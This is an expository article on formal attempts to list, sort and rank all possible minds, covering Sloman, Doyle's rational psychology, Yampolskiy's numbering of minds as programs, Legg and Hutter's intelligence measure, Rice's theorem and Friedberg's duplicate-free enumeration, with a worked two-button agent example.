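# Formal Enumerations and Orderings of Possible Minds

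## What would it mean to list, sort or rank all possible minds?

The space of possible minds is the collection of every mind that could exist. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the animals of this planet, extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that people might build. The phrase comes from Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Several writers have since tried to formalize the idea by treating each mind as a computer program, or as an agent that perceives and acts, and then numbering the minds, grouping them or ranking them by ability. This work draws on the theory of computation, the philosophy of mind and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward.

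### Sloman's proposal

In passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman observes that adults differ from infants, that humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and that two computers from the same production line can differ greatly once they run different programs. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for one major boundary between things with minds and things without. In his words, "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". It has many breaks and many extremes, and thermostats and engine speed controllers are at one of the simple extremes.

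*An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, a later paper by Sloman (2010), gives an example of why a single boundary is hard to draw. Suppose that introspection, the ability to inspect one's own states, marks the boundary. Sloman points out that a program checking whether two of its registers hold the same value is already inspecting its own state, so nearly every program passes. The register check would fail a stricter test that requires a part that observes the rest of the system while it is running, describes what it finds in general terms ("this problem is going badly") and stores the description for later use. But many intermediate tests are possible, and each added requirement is a break of the kind Sloman had in mind, since a design either has the self-observing part or lacks it.

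Someone could object that this only shows that the word "introspection" is vague, and that there may be a sharp line somewhere else. Shanahan describes the intuition behind this objection, which is that a thing is either capable of suffering or it isn't, and nobody gets to decide which. He doubts that the intuition holds up when we look closely at how people use the word "conscious", but he doesn't refute it. Sloman's claim is therefore safer as a claim about abilities and designs than as a claim about experience.

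Sloman set researchers two tasks. The first was to survey what different minds can and cannot do, including internal abilities such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. The second was to explain those abilities, which he proposed doing by describing minds as virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as a pattern of activity in another machine, as an operating system does in a computer, and an engineer can explain how it works without mentioning transistors. This suits his purpose because the designer of such a system knows of internal states that an observer might never find from its outward behaviour.

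Progress has been slow. Sloman later recast the project as the study of two spaces, one of designs and one of the requirements that designs meet, and how they relate. In 2010 he wrote that the field still lacked good concepts for comparing designs or requirements. Ball judged in 2022 that the mapping had scarcely begun. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Ball, 2026), a talk synopsis, still proposes a unified way to think about minds, with plants, bacteria and machines among the candidates.

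### Three different projects

Listing, sorting and ranking minds are separate tasks, though a paper may cover more than one. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) numbers minds, classifies them and discusses measures of their intelligence.

Listing minds means giving each one its own whole number. Yampolskiy does this by reading a mind's program as a binary number. Such a list requires a notation in which every mind has a finite description, and a test that separates descriptions of minds from descriptions of everything else. Counting minds rather than descriptions also requires a way to tell when two descriptions are of the same mind. Minds that are next to each other on the list need not be similar.

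Sorting minds requires more than listing them. The computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed a study of all possible minds in a 1982 report, two years before Sloman's paper. The revised version, Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, calls the study "rational psychology". Its aim is to find the equivalence classes of minds, which are groups whose members count as the same for some purpose, with every mind in exactly one group. Among fractions, for example, 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 belong to the same class. Doyle wanted any two minds with the same classification to be isomorphic, meaning that their parts and the relations among the parts match one for one. He also wanted looser relations, such as the one between a particular person's psychology and the general human psychology of which it is a more detailed version. A sorter therefore has to decide first which structure matters, and a notation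 alone doesn't settle that. Doyle doubted that anyone could fix the full range of minds in advance. He noted that biologists had given up on defining living things and made room for new ones as they turned up.

Ranking minds requires a consistent rule for when one mind stands above another, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. It also requires some reason to care about the result. Numbering minds already puts them in an order, but only by label. Legg and Hutter rank agents by a single number, their average success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, says that comparing designs can instead produce a structured account of their strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, as a useful consumer report does, without producing a number or a complete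 ordering.

### An agent with two buttons

A very small agent can illustrate the formal terms. In each cycle it presses one of two buttons, L or R, and then sees a lamp either dark or lit. It receives a reward of 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The agent has two possible actions and two possible percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) divides interaction into actions and percepts in this way, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still does.

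A history is the record of everything the agent has done and perceived so far. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a **policy** as a rule that gives the next action for every history. Legg and Hutter also allow policies that choose at random with fixed probabilities. The number of policies grows very fast with the number of cycles. Over two cycles, the two-button agent can face five histories, which are the empty one at the start and four after the first press, one for each combination of button and lamp. Two choices for each of five histories make 2⁵ = 32 policies. Over three cycles there are 21 histories and more than two million policies.

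An **environment** is whatever answers the actions with percepts. Here are two for the lamp:

- In *Right*, the lamp lights whenever the agent presses R.
- In *Switch*, it lights whenever the press differs from the one before, so the first press always leaves it dark. Legg and Hutter use a version of this one.

The **value** of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. An endless run could pile up endless reward, so the usual practice is to discount, that is, to count later rewards for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the value is the expected size of

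(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

The division keeps the result between 0 and 1. The choice of γ strongly affects how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred away. They disliked having such an adjustable parameter in a definition of intelligence, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For the lamp, γ = 1/2 keeps the arithmetic easy, since the first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on.

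| Policy | Value in *Right* | Value in *Switch* |
|---|---|---|
| Always press R | 1 | 0 |
| Start with L; repeat the press if the lamp lit, change if it stayed dark | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Start with L and alternate | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always press L | 0 | 0 |

One cautious rule for ranking the four policies puts one above another only if it does at least as well in both environments and better in at least one. "Always press L" then comes below the other three, but the rule doesn't rank those three against one another, because each does better than each of the others in one environment. This is a **partial order**, an order that may leave some pairs unranked. A **total order** ranks every pair, as height does for people of different heights.

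Averaging the two columns turns the partial order into a total one, provided somebody chooses the weights. With three quarters of the weight on *Right*, "always press R" scores 0.75, the repeat-or-change policy about 0.46 and the alternating policy about 0.38. With three quarters on *Switch*, they score 0.25, about 0.38 and about 0.46 respectively. Changing only the weights has reversed the order of the top three policies.

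### Programs and their lengths

Legg and Hutter base their weights on program length. A **program** is a finite string of symbols that a given machine can run. "Press L; from then on, repeat the last press if the lamp lit and change it if not" becomes a program when written in a programming language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the underlying idea that a task is computable if one can specify a sequence of instructions that completes it when some machine carries them out. What counts as an instruction seems to depend on the machine, but Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, give the idea a definite form. A **universal machine** is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a translation. A laptop does this on a small scale when it uses an emulator to play games written for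 an old console.

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on one chosen universal machine, the reference machine. In symbols, K(x) is the length of the shortest p for which U(p) = x, where U is the reference machine. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has very low complexity because a short program can print a zero in a loop. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The same holds for environments. *Right* and *Switch* take a line or two of code each, while a lamp that follows a stored record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about as long as the record. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

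Program lengths can serve as weights only for things that have programs, and some infinite sets are too large for every member to have one. A set is **countable** if its members can be arranged in a list, possibly endless, so that each appears after finitely many steps. Programs are countable because they can be listed from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length. A set is **uncountable** if no such list can contain all its members. The policies of the two-button agent are uncountable if it runs for ever, by an argument that Georg Cantor published in 1891. Given any numbered list of policies, we can also number the histories, since they are finite strings. We can then define a policy that, on history number n, presses the button that policy number n does not press. This policy differs from every policy on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete.

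Even an agent with two buttons and a lamp has more possible policies than there are programs, so most policies have no program that computes them. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem with environments. The set of all environments is uncountable and includes some that no finite text describes and that no computer could use to test anything, so they kept only the computable ones. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also starts with a countably infinite class of environments and assumes only that the true environment belongs to it.

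### The assumption that a mind is a computation

Minds can be put in a numbered list only if they are countable, and the usual way to make them countable is to assume that a computation determines each mind. *Artificial Fun* (2016) makes this assumption explicitly and treats the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms. Yampolskiy supports the assumption by arguing that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. Since those simulations are programs, like any designed AI, he concludes that the space of minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when suitably embodied.

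The philosopher John Searle rejects the step from simulation to mind. Yampolskiy infers that the mind is a computer program from the claim that a computer can simulate the brain's operations, but Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* treats these as separate questions. In *Can Computers Think*, Searle argues that a program is defined by its form alone, and its zeros and ones don't even stand for numbers, whereas a thought is about something, such as Kansas City. Having a mind therefore takes more than running through formal steps. Yampolskiy agrees that a bare string is not a mind, which is why he requires embodiment, but that condition concerns intelligent behaviour, so it does not really answer Searle's objection about meaning.

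Doyle objects for a different reason. He suspects that the limits of computation are a fact about this universe, like the physical limits on how much weight people can lift. Other universes might have machines that can compute more than Turing machines can, and leaving the inhabitants of those universes out of a study of all possible minds would be "nothing but chauvinism". If every uncomputable policy could belong to a mind, then by Cantor's argument no list can include all possible minds.

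The assumption matters most for listing. Doyle's sorting doesn't need it, and Legg and Hutter's ranking requires computable environments but applies to any agent, including an uncomputable function or a person pressing keys. A reader who sides with Searle could accept that the ranking orders agents by behaviour and still deny that all of them have minds.

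## Can every possible mind be given a number?

If every mind is a program, minds are easy to number, because a computer stores any program as a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number in binary. Yampolskiy made this argument in 2014 and again in *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023). He concluded from the numbering that there are infinitely many minds, that one of them is the smallest, and that a simple procedure can generate every one. The numbering holds up well, but the claim about the procedure mostly does not.

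### From programs to numbers

Numbering programs is as old as the theory of computation. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) wrote each of his abstract machines as a line of characters and then replaced every character with a digit from 1 to 7. One of his simplest machines gets the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. A machine's number determines its instructions, so different sets of instructions never share a number. Binary strings need an extra 1 in front before they are read as numbers, because otherwise 1, 01 and 001 would all get the same number.

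One behaviour can have infinitely many numbers, though. Turing adds a superfluous instruction to the same machine and gets a second, longer number, although the machine still prints the same digits. Each further superfluous instruction gives another number.

The weak point is the assumption that every mind is a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a physical argument for part of it. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps enormously more slowly. So no physical machine, however intelligent, can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Fox presents this as a well-supported thesis about physics, not a proof. It doesn't answer Doyle's objection about minds in other universes, because it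 applies only to this one, or Searle's objection, because it concerns only what a mind computes.

### Infinitely many minds, and the smallest one

Yampolskiy's first proof of infinitude starts with a mind M whose favourite number is N. Copying M and changing the favourite number to N + 1 gives a new mind, and repeating this gives infinitely many. He assumes that one differing fact is enough to make two minds different, and supports this with the example of identical twins, who share a blueprint but have separate minds because they have had different experiences. Each of these minds is a whole number, so the set of minds is infinite and countable.

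In a second proof, he keeps the mind's knowledge the same and slows its computation. One version waits a nanosecond after every step, the next waits two, and so on. He adds that a similar proof could use versions of the same mind with more and more sensors or limbs.

The favourite-number proof is better than the delay proof because its copies would give different answers if asked for their favourite number. The delayed copies need not behave differently. In the lamp example, where the environment waits for each press, they would all have the same policy. They differ only where the environment keeps changing during the delay, and there, as Yampolskiy notes, the faster ones would dominate. The delay argument would also prove that there are infinitely many spreadsheets, one for each length of pause. Its result follows from the fact that programming languages don't limit padding, and shows nothing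 particular to minds.

Any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, so some mind comes first on the list. Yampolskiy suggests looking for it among universal Turing machines, if we accept that these are minds, and he mentions one with four internal states and six symbols that needs only 22 instructions. But the number of instructions is not the value of a binary string, and which program has the lowest value depends on the notation, since the designer of a programming language can assign the number 0 to any program. It is also hard to see how a universal machine with nothing to run meets his definition of a mind, which is an intelligence with knowledge about its environment.

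A mind's place on the list doesn't measure its complexity either. He suggests using Kolmogorov complexity for that, although no program can compute it in general.

If there are infinitely many minds, there is no largest one. However, Yampolskiy also says that if minds must have a body, the largest may be a design at the physical limits of computation. This conflicts with the proofs that there are infinitely many minds. If no body can hold a program longer than L bits, there are at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 programs, so the number of minds is finite. To keep infinitely many minds, he has to count an ideal machine with unlimited memory as a body, which he does elsewhere.

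He also concludes that a mind can never be completely destroyed, because its number always exists. *Artificial Fun* repeats this conclusion along with the claim that minds are countable. The conclusion is true only in the sense that every unwritten novel already exists, since novels have numbers too. The number alone is not yet a mind under his own requirement that minds be embodied.

### Testing each number in turn

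Yampolskiy's procedure for generating all minds starts with a whole number (he uses 42, though 0 would be safer) and checks whether it encodes a mind. If it does, the procedure adds it to the list. If not, the procedure discards it and, in either case, goes on to the next number. He says that every mind will eventually appear.

The whole difficulty is in checking whether each number encodes a mind. The check has to finish for every number, because if it gets stuck on 5,000, it never reaches 5,001. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as the obstacle to such a check.

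Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can tell whether a program has a given property if the property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't. The result builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem in every case.

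Suppose a test could correctly determine whether any given program behaves like a mind. Let M be a program that passes, and let A be any other program. We can then write a combined program that first runs A without showing any output and then, if A ever stops, behaves exactly like M.

- If A stops, the combined program behaves like M, so it passes the test.
- If A never stops, the combined program never does anything, so it fails.

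The verdict on the combined program would therefore reveal whether A stops. Since A could be any program, the mind test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. (If someone insists that a program that never does anything is a mind, the same argument works with a program that fails the test in place of M.)

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand symbols or contains an instruction to store a description of the program's own state. Another program can check for such properties by reading the text, and it will always finish. Yampolskiy's description of the theorem as forbidding us to determine any non-trivial property of random programs is therefore too broad. If having a mind depends on how a program is written, as it might on Sloman's view that minds differ in design, the theorem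 is no obstacle to the list.

A text-based test can give different results for two programs that behave identically, such as Turing's machine with and without the superfluous instruction. It also can't show that a given part of the program ever runs. A programmer could place the self-describing part after a computation that may never end, and determining whether that part runs would then require solving the halting problem.

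The theorem also doesn't rule out verdicts on particular programs. Rice remarks that special methods will exist for particular functions, and he excludes only a single method that works for all of them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, infer from the theorem that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Fox replies that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable, so a test for intelligence may be possible. In any case, the inference is too quick, because people could recognise a particular machine as superintelligent without a method that works on every possible program.

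### What a time limit leaves out

Yampolskiy proposes putting an arbitrary time limit on the check. The procedure then never gets stuck, but it no longer finds every mind, as his delayed minds show. Suppose the test runs each candidate for one hour, and a candidate needs a million steps to show that it is a mind. A copy that pauses for more than 3.6 milliseconds after each step won't finish in the hour. At most the first 3.6 million delayed copies can pass, and the infinitely many slower ones fail, although by his second proof each of them is a mind. The favourite-number copies have a similar problem once N has more digits than the test has time to read.

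The limit also lets in programs that don't belong. A program that behaves well for an hour and then freezes for ever would pass.

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives some support for letting the limit grow with the length of the program. For each length there is a critical time after which any program still running will never stop, so a limit set there would exclude no program that eventually stops. But no program can work out a safe limit for every length, because that would solve the halting problem too. Such limits also grow extremely fast. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a Turing machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

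According to *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, few programs run for a very long time and then stop. A generous time limit would therefore be enough to collect a large sample of programs, but not to guarantee that every mind will appear.

For some definitions of a mind, giving up numerical order works better than setting a time limit. Rice describes running all the programs side by side and listing each one as soon as its output includes some finite pattern. If the definition of a mind were "can produce one of these hour-long conversations", every mind would eventually be listed, and a program that got stuck would not hold up the others. The programs would be listed in the order in which they pass. The list couldn't be in numerical order, as Yampolskiy's is, because then we could decide whether number 5,000 is a mind by waiting for the list to go past 5,000, and by Rice's theorem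 no such decision method exists.

This works only for behaviour that appears within a finite time. If a program will never pass, someone waiting for it to do so will never find that out.

### Programs that always answer

A policy gives an action for every history, so a program that fails to output an action for any one history doesn't compute a policy. To list all the computable policies, we need a complete list of programs that always output an action. Testing a program on finitely many histories can't prove that it will output an action for the rest, and a diagonal argument shows that no program can produce the complete list.

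Consider again the agent with two buttons, L and R. Suppose a program called Lister prints an endless list of agent programs. Every program on the list always answers, and every computable policy belongs to at least one of them. If we also number the histories, we can build a contrary agent. On history number n, it runs Lister until the n-th program appears, runs that program on history n, and presses the button that program did not choose.

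Lister keeps printing and the listed programs always answer, so the contrary agent always answers too. Its policy is computable, so it must belong to some program on the list, say program number 12. But on history number 12 the contrary agent presses the button that program 12 doesn't press. This contradicts their having the same policy, so Lister can't exist. *A Universal Program (4)*, a set of lecture slides by Mascagni, gives the same proof for programs that output numbers, where the contrary program adds 1 to the answer instead of switching buttons.

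A designer can get a reliable list by using a restricted programming language in which every program always finishes. But the contrary agent built from that list follows a computable policy that no program in the language implements, so the list is incomplete.

Cantor's argument in the previous section used the same diagonal method to show that the set of all policies, computable or not, is uncountable. The computable policies do have numbers, since each has a program, but no program can pick out exactly the numbers whose programs compute policies. Turing warned against confusing these two results. He wrote that the diagonal argument doesn't prove that computable sequences can't be listed at all, because that conclusion wrongly assumes that the sequence built to differ from every sequence in the list is computable.

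Turing's own proof uses a procedure like Yampolskiy's. He imagines a machine that goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on, tests whether each is the number of a machine that keeps printing digits for ever, and copies one digit from the output of each machine that passes. When it reaches its own number, it must pass or fail itself. If it passes itself, it has to copy a digit of its own output that it hasn't worked out yet, and the only way to work out that digit is to copy it, so it gets stuck. If it fails itself, it moves on to the next number and keeps printing digits for ever. Either verdict is wrong, so no such test can exist.

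### Numbering policies directly

When a run has a fixed number of steps, policies are easy to number without any test. Over three steps, the two-button agent chooses once before it has seen anything, once after seeing the lamp dark or lit, and once after seeing one of four sequences of two percepts. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible percept histories. With two choices for each, there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies (those that never choose at random).

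The previous section counted 21 histories and more than two million policies for the same three cycles, because it included the agent's own actions in the histories. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that a deterministic agent can work out its past actions from what it has perceived, so percept histories are enough to fix what it does. An agent that always starts with L never uses its instructions for histories that start with R. Each of the 128 ways of behaving reaches only 7 of the 21 histories. The choices on the other 14 make no difference, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies produce each way of behaving.

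Writing 0 for L and 1 for R turns each of the 128 policies into a seven-digit binary number, with the choices in the order empty history, dark, lit, dark-dark, dark-lit, lit-dark, lit-lit. "Always press L" is 0000000, or number 0, and "always press R" is 1111111, or number 127. The policy that starts with L, then repeats its last press if the lamp lit and switches if it didn't, is 0100110, or number 38. Every number from 0 to 127 stands for exactly one policy, and no two stand for the same one.

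The numbers soon become enormous. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula. With a actions, o percepts and h steps, the number of deterministic policies is

a^((oʰ − 1)/(o − 1))

For ten steps with two buttons and one lamp, this is 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

If the run never ends, the scheme fails, because a policy then needs an endless string of digits, one for every percept history, and every whole number has only finitely many. The scheme also isn't specific to minds, since it numbers trivial policies such as "always press L" as well.

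### Running everything without a test

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes a program that would produce all the minds that arise in computable universes without having to recognise them. He assumes that time in each universe moves in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the universe's state at each step. He lists all programs from shortest to longest and reads the output of each as the history of a universe, with commas separating the states.

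The programs take turns. The first program on the list runs for one instruction on every second step, the second program on every second one of the remaining steps, and so on down the list. A program that gets stuck doesn't hold up the others, so the computer eventually computes every moment of every computable universe, including any moments that contain minds. Program number 100 doesn't get its first turn until step 2⁹⁹, which is about 6 × 10²⁹. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by such delays, because the inhabitants of a universe can't notice how long the computer takes between one moment of their time and the next.

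The program that does all this is very short, much shorter than a program for almost any single universe. It doesn't have to test whether anything is a mind, so it avoids Rice's theorem. Schmidhuber says the programmer need not be very smart or recognise the life that appears.

But this numbers universes rather than minds, and a universe can have more than one number because different programs may compute it. A mind would be some stretch of symbols inside a universe's history, and picking it out would take the kind of test that the program didn't need. Schmidhuber doubts that there is one correct way to pick out even living things, since one observer will see noise where another sees life.

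## When are two programs the same mind?

Counting minds requires a rule for when two programs are the same mind. If every distinct string is a separate mind, superfluous instructions like the one Turing added can turn a single thermostat program into infinitely many minds, but if only behaviour matters, all those strings are the same mind.

### Four rules and one pair of programs

Here are two programs for the agent with two buttons and a lamp:

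- *Repeater* stores the button to press next. It starts with L and switches the stored button whenever the lamp stays dark.
- *Counter* stores the number of times the lamp has stayed dark. It presses L when that number is even and R when it is odd.

The programs Repeater and Counter both have the repeat-or-change policy from the earlier lamp example. If the lamp is dark, dark and then lit, both press L next, but Repeater's memory contains "L" and Counter's contains "2".

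| Rule | Same mind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | No | The programs are different strings. |
| Same algorithm | Disputed | One switches a button and the other counts. |
| Same policy | Yes | They press the same button after every history. |
| Same policy and same stored knowledge | No | Counter knows how often the lamp stayed dark, and Repeater knows only whether that number is even or odd. |

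Comparing program texts is easy, but under that rule adding a comment or a blank space would create a new mind. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls textual sameness too fine and sameness of function too coarse. In one of his examples, an efficient method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points gives the same answer as a search through every possible network, though the search can take far longer. The policy rule also treats a program that works out its answers and a lookup table that stores them as one mind. By Rice's theorem, no program can apply the policy rule in every case.

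### Why "same algorithm" doesn't settle it

Counting algorithms looks like a sensible compromise between counting programs and counting functions. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky groups programs that implement the same algorithm, and algorithms that compute the same function. He concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision".

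Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder. For 100 and 6, this takes 18 subtractions or 3 divisions. Mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who can subtract but not divide can use only Euclid's version. The answer also depends on the purpose. A programmer short of computing time has a reason to distinguish the versions, but a mathematician who needs only the idea for a proof may not.

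Small differences that add up are a worse problem for counting. Programs fall into classes only if, whenever A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues describe chains of programs in which neighbours seem to share an algorithm but the two ends don't. Repeater and Counter are the ends of such a chain. If Counter's number goes back to 0 after reaching 1, the program is just Repeater with different labels. The next versions go back to 0 after 3, after 5, after 7, and so on. The policy never changes and no single step looks like a new algorithm, but a version that counts past a billion before going back to 0 is, in practice, Counter.

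Doubrovinski defines a distance between programs with the same behaviour, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. He considers transformations that a computer can apply to any program without changing what the program computes, such as adding a comment. A chain of these transformations leads from one program to another with the same behaviour. The complexity of a chain is the Kolmogorov complexity of its most complex step, and the distance between two programs is the complexity of the simplest chain connecting them. Padded copies are close together, because even a million comments can be added in a chain of simple steps. Repeater and Counter can't be much further apart than the combined length of their texts, because one transformation swaps those two texts and leaves every other program unchanged.

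A cut-off on this distance would avoid the problem of small steps. If A is within 50 bits of B and B is within 50 bits of C, then A is within 50 bits of C, because joining two chains makes no step more complex. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and any choice splits the programs with a single behaviour into infinitely many classes. Only finitely many transformations are below a given cut-off, so if there were finitely many classes, a computer could list every program with that behaviour by starting with one from each class and applying the transformations in every order. No computer can produce such a list. Doubrovinski uses this argument to prove that the distances have no upper limit. He also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate the distances even roughly.

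### One differing fact

Yampolskiy's favourite-number proof relies on the rule that two minds are different if they differ in a single fact. This makes his conclusion that there are infinitely many minds trivial, since the same rule implies that there are infinitely many address books, one for each extra phone number.

The rule also means that no mind lasts long. Counter becomes a new mind each time the lamp stays dark, and a person becomes a new mind on learning a neighbour's name. Yampolskiy writes that, taken to the extreme, "a simple act of learning new information transforms you into a different mind". He also suggests that drink, stress or lack of sleep can temporarily produce a different mind with the same knowledge. Counting minds this way means counting momentary states, whereas most people would say that a child who learns a word is still the same child.

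Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy says that two minds able to predict each other perfectly must be identical. This is close to the policy rule, but it conflicts with the rule about facts. Two copies of Counter, one with 2 in its memory and the other with 4, will press the same buttons for ever if they are given the same lamps from now on. Anyone who can predict one can therefore predict the other, even though they store different facts.

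### Testing a copied mind

Yampolskiy also proposes a test of whether a copied mind, possibly on different hardware, is identical to the original. The original mind questions the copy by text alone, so that unusual hardware won't prejudice the examiner. Good questions concern preferences, passwords and recent dreams. Questions about hardware can mislead, because a human and a robot copy may answer differently when asked if they are hungry. In another version, a third party questions both minds and checks that they always give the same answer. The test works only immediately after copying, before either mind learns anything new.

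If one differing fact is enough to make two minds different, the original cannot question its copy without making them different. After one question, the original remembers asking it and the copy remembers answering it. A third party who tests whether they are the same mind avoids this problem by asking both the same questions.

Neither version of the test can detect a difference that doesn't affect the answers. No examiner could tell Repeater from Counter by watching the buttons, because neither program can report what is in its memory. An impostor with good records could answer the questions about passwords. Every test also has finitely many questions, so a copy that first differs on question 1,001 would pass a 1,000-question test. Yampolskiy thinks the test could indirectly check for consciousness by comparing experiences. But the examiner receives only answers, and someone who doubts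 that the copy has experiences will also doubt that its answers are evidence of them.

### Doyle's rational psychology

Doyle compares minds by their structure. He follows group theory, a branch of algebra that sorts groups into classes of isomorphic ones, meaning groups with the same structure. A complete classification of minds would likewise let researchers choose a standard representative from each class. Doyle called his field "cognitive science" in the 1982 report, then renamed it "rational psychology" in *What is Rational Psychology?* (1983). The new name imitates "rational mechanics", the mathematical study of motion that goes back to Newton. "Rational" refers to the method, which is reasoning rather than experiment, and the minds studied may be quite irrational.

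In this scheme, a psychology is a theory of how some agent is organised and behaves. A mind is a realisation of a psychology, meaning something that the theory correctly describes. Doyle's example is a machine that sells sodas for ten cents. It has one state for "nothing paid" and another for "five cents paid". A nickel moves it from the first state to the second, and another nickel releases a soda and moves it back. Anything with two states related in this way realises the theory, whatever it is made of.

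Doyle adds that the theory must be narrow, meaning it refers only to the agent's own parts. A soda machine with an empty rack cannot detect that nothing fell out, so a narrow theory of the machine includes the signal to the dispenser but not the soda.

Maps between psychologies show how minds are related. Isomorphic minds match state for state and step for step. A homomorphism also preserves every step, but it may merge several states into one. Doyle wanted this looser relation between a particular person's psychology and the general human one.

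A homomorphism from Counter onto Repeater maps every even count to "L next" and every odd count to "R next". Whenever Counter adds 1, Repeater switches buttons, so the map preserves each step. The two are not isomorphic, because Repeater has two states and Counter has infinitely many. Doyle's scheme therefore puts them in different classes, but it also identifies Counter as a more detailed version of Repeater, which none of the four rules does.

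The classes still depend on the choice of theory. Suppose a programmer adds an idle instruction to Repeater. The padded copy is isomorphic to the original if the theory describes one step per button press, but not if it describes one step per instruction, because the copy then has an extra state. Doyle accepts this dependence and calls minds "not natural objects but theory-relative".

His definition leaves four matters open, and he uses them as dimensions for sorting minds:

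- what a mind's parts are, such as beliefs and desires, or Freud's ego and id
- how complex its structure is
- whether a machine could carry it out
- whether each state determines the next

Doyle called it chauvinistic to limit the field to what is computable, and he also had a practical objection. Mathematicians find some facts about whole numbers, such as the prime number theorem, most easily by working with real and complex numbers. Facts about computable minds might likewise be easier to find by studying a wider range of minds.

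Doyle's classification also counts any object with an accurate internal description as a possible mind. His examples include the US economy, *Hamlet* and the natural numbers. He found the "intellectual imperialism" of this distasteful, but he argued that a classification needs its bizarre cases and that researchers can draw distinctions later. Because it doesn't separate minds from everything else, his proposal is really a classification of structures in general. His later work under the same name was narrower. *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1994) develops the mathematics of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can make a reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion.

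### Listing every behaviour exactly once

Under the policy rule, the obvious way to make a list without repetition is to go through all programs and cross out duplicates, but no program can recognise every duplicate. Diagonal Argument's blog post *Friedberg's Enumeration without Duplication* (2019) explains that recognising them is even harder than the halting problem, because it involves checking infinitely many inputs rather than one run.

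Friedberg (1958), in *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration*, proved that a single procedure can list every partial computable function exactly once. These are the functions that programs compute, including those with no value for some inputs because the program never stops.

Friedberg imagines a clerk who runs all the ordinary programs in turns and builds up a new list of entries. Simplified a little, the clerk works like this:

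1. The clerk gives a program an entry and copies the program's answers into it as they arrive.
2. If the answers so far match those of an earlier program over some initial stretch, the clerk abandons the entry. The program can get a new entry later, and the stretch is longer for later entries. A program that really differs from all earlier ones therefore loses only finitely many entries.
3. If a program's answers so far already appear in a suitable abandoned entry, the clerk leaves things alone for the moment.
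4. If updating an entry would make it identical to another, the clerk adds a made-up answer to the other one, for an input that has not come up anywhere.

An abandoned entry has only finitely many answers. A function defined on finitely many inputs is computable, so the entry belongs on the list. The clerk acts on the answers so far and repairs the list when new ones arrive, without ever having to decide whether two programs are the same.

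The list can't be used to test whether two programs compute the same function, because we would have to look up each program's place on it, and no program can work out where an ordinary program's function appears. This argument comes from Liu's *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions Without Repetition*, which gives a similar list for functions computed by programs whose loops have a length fixed in advance. Such programs always finish, so Liu's method is simpler. At each stage it adds the first program that differs from every program already listed on at least one of the inputs checked so far.

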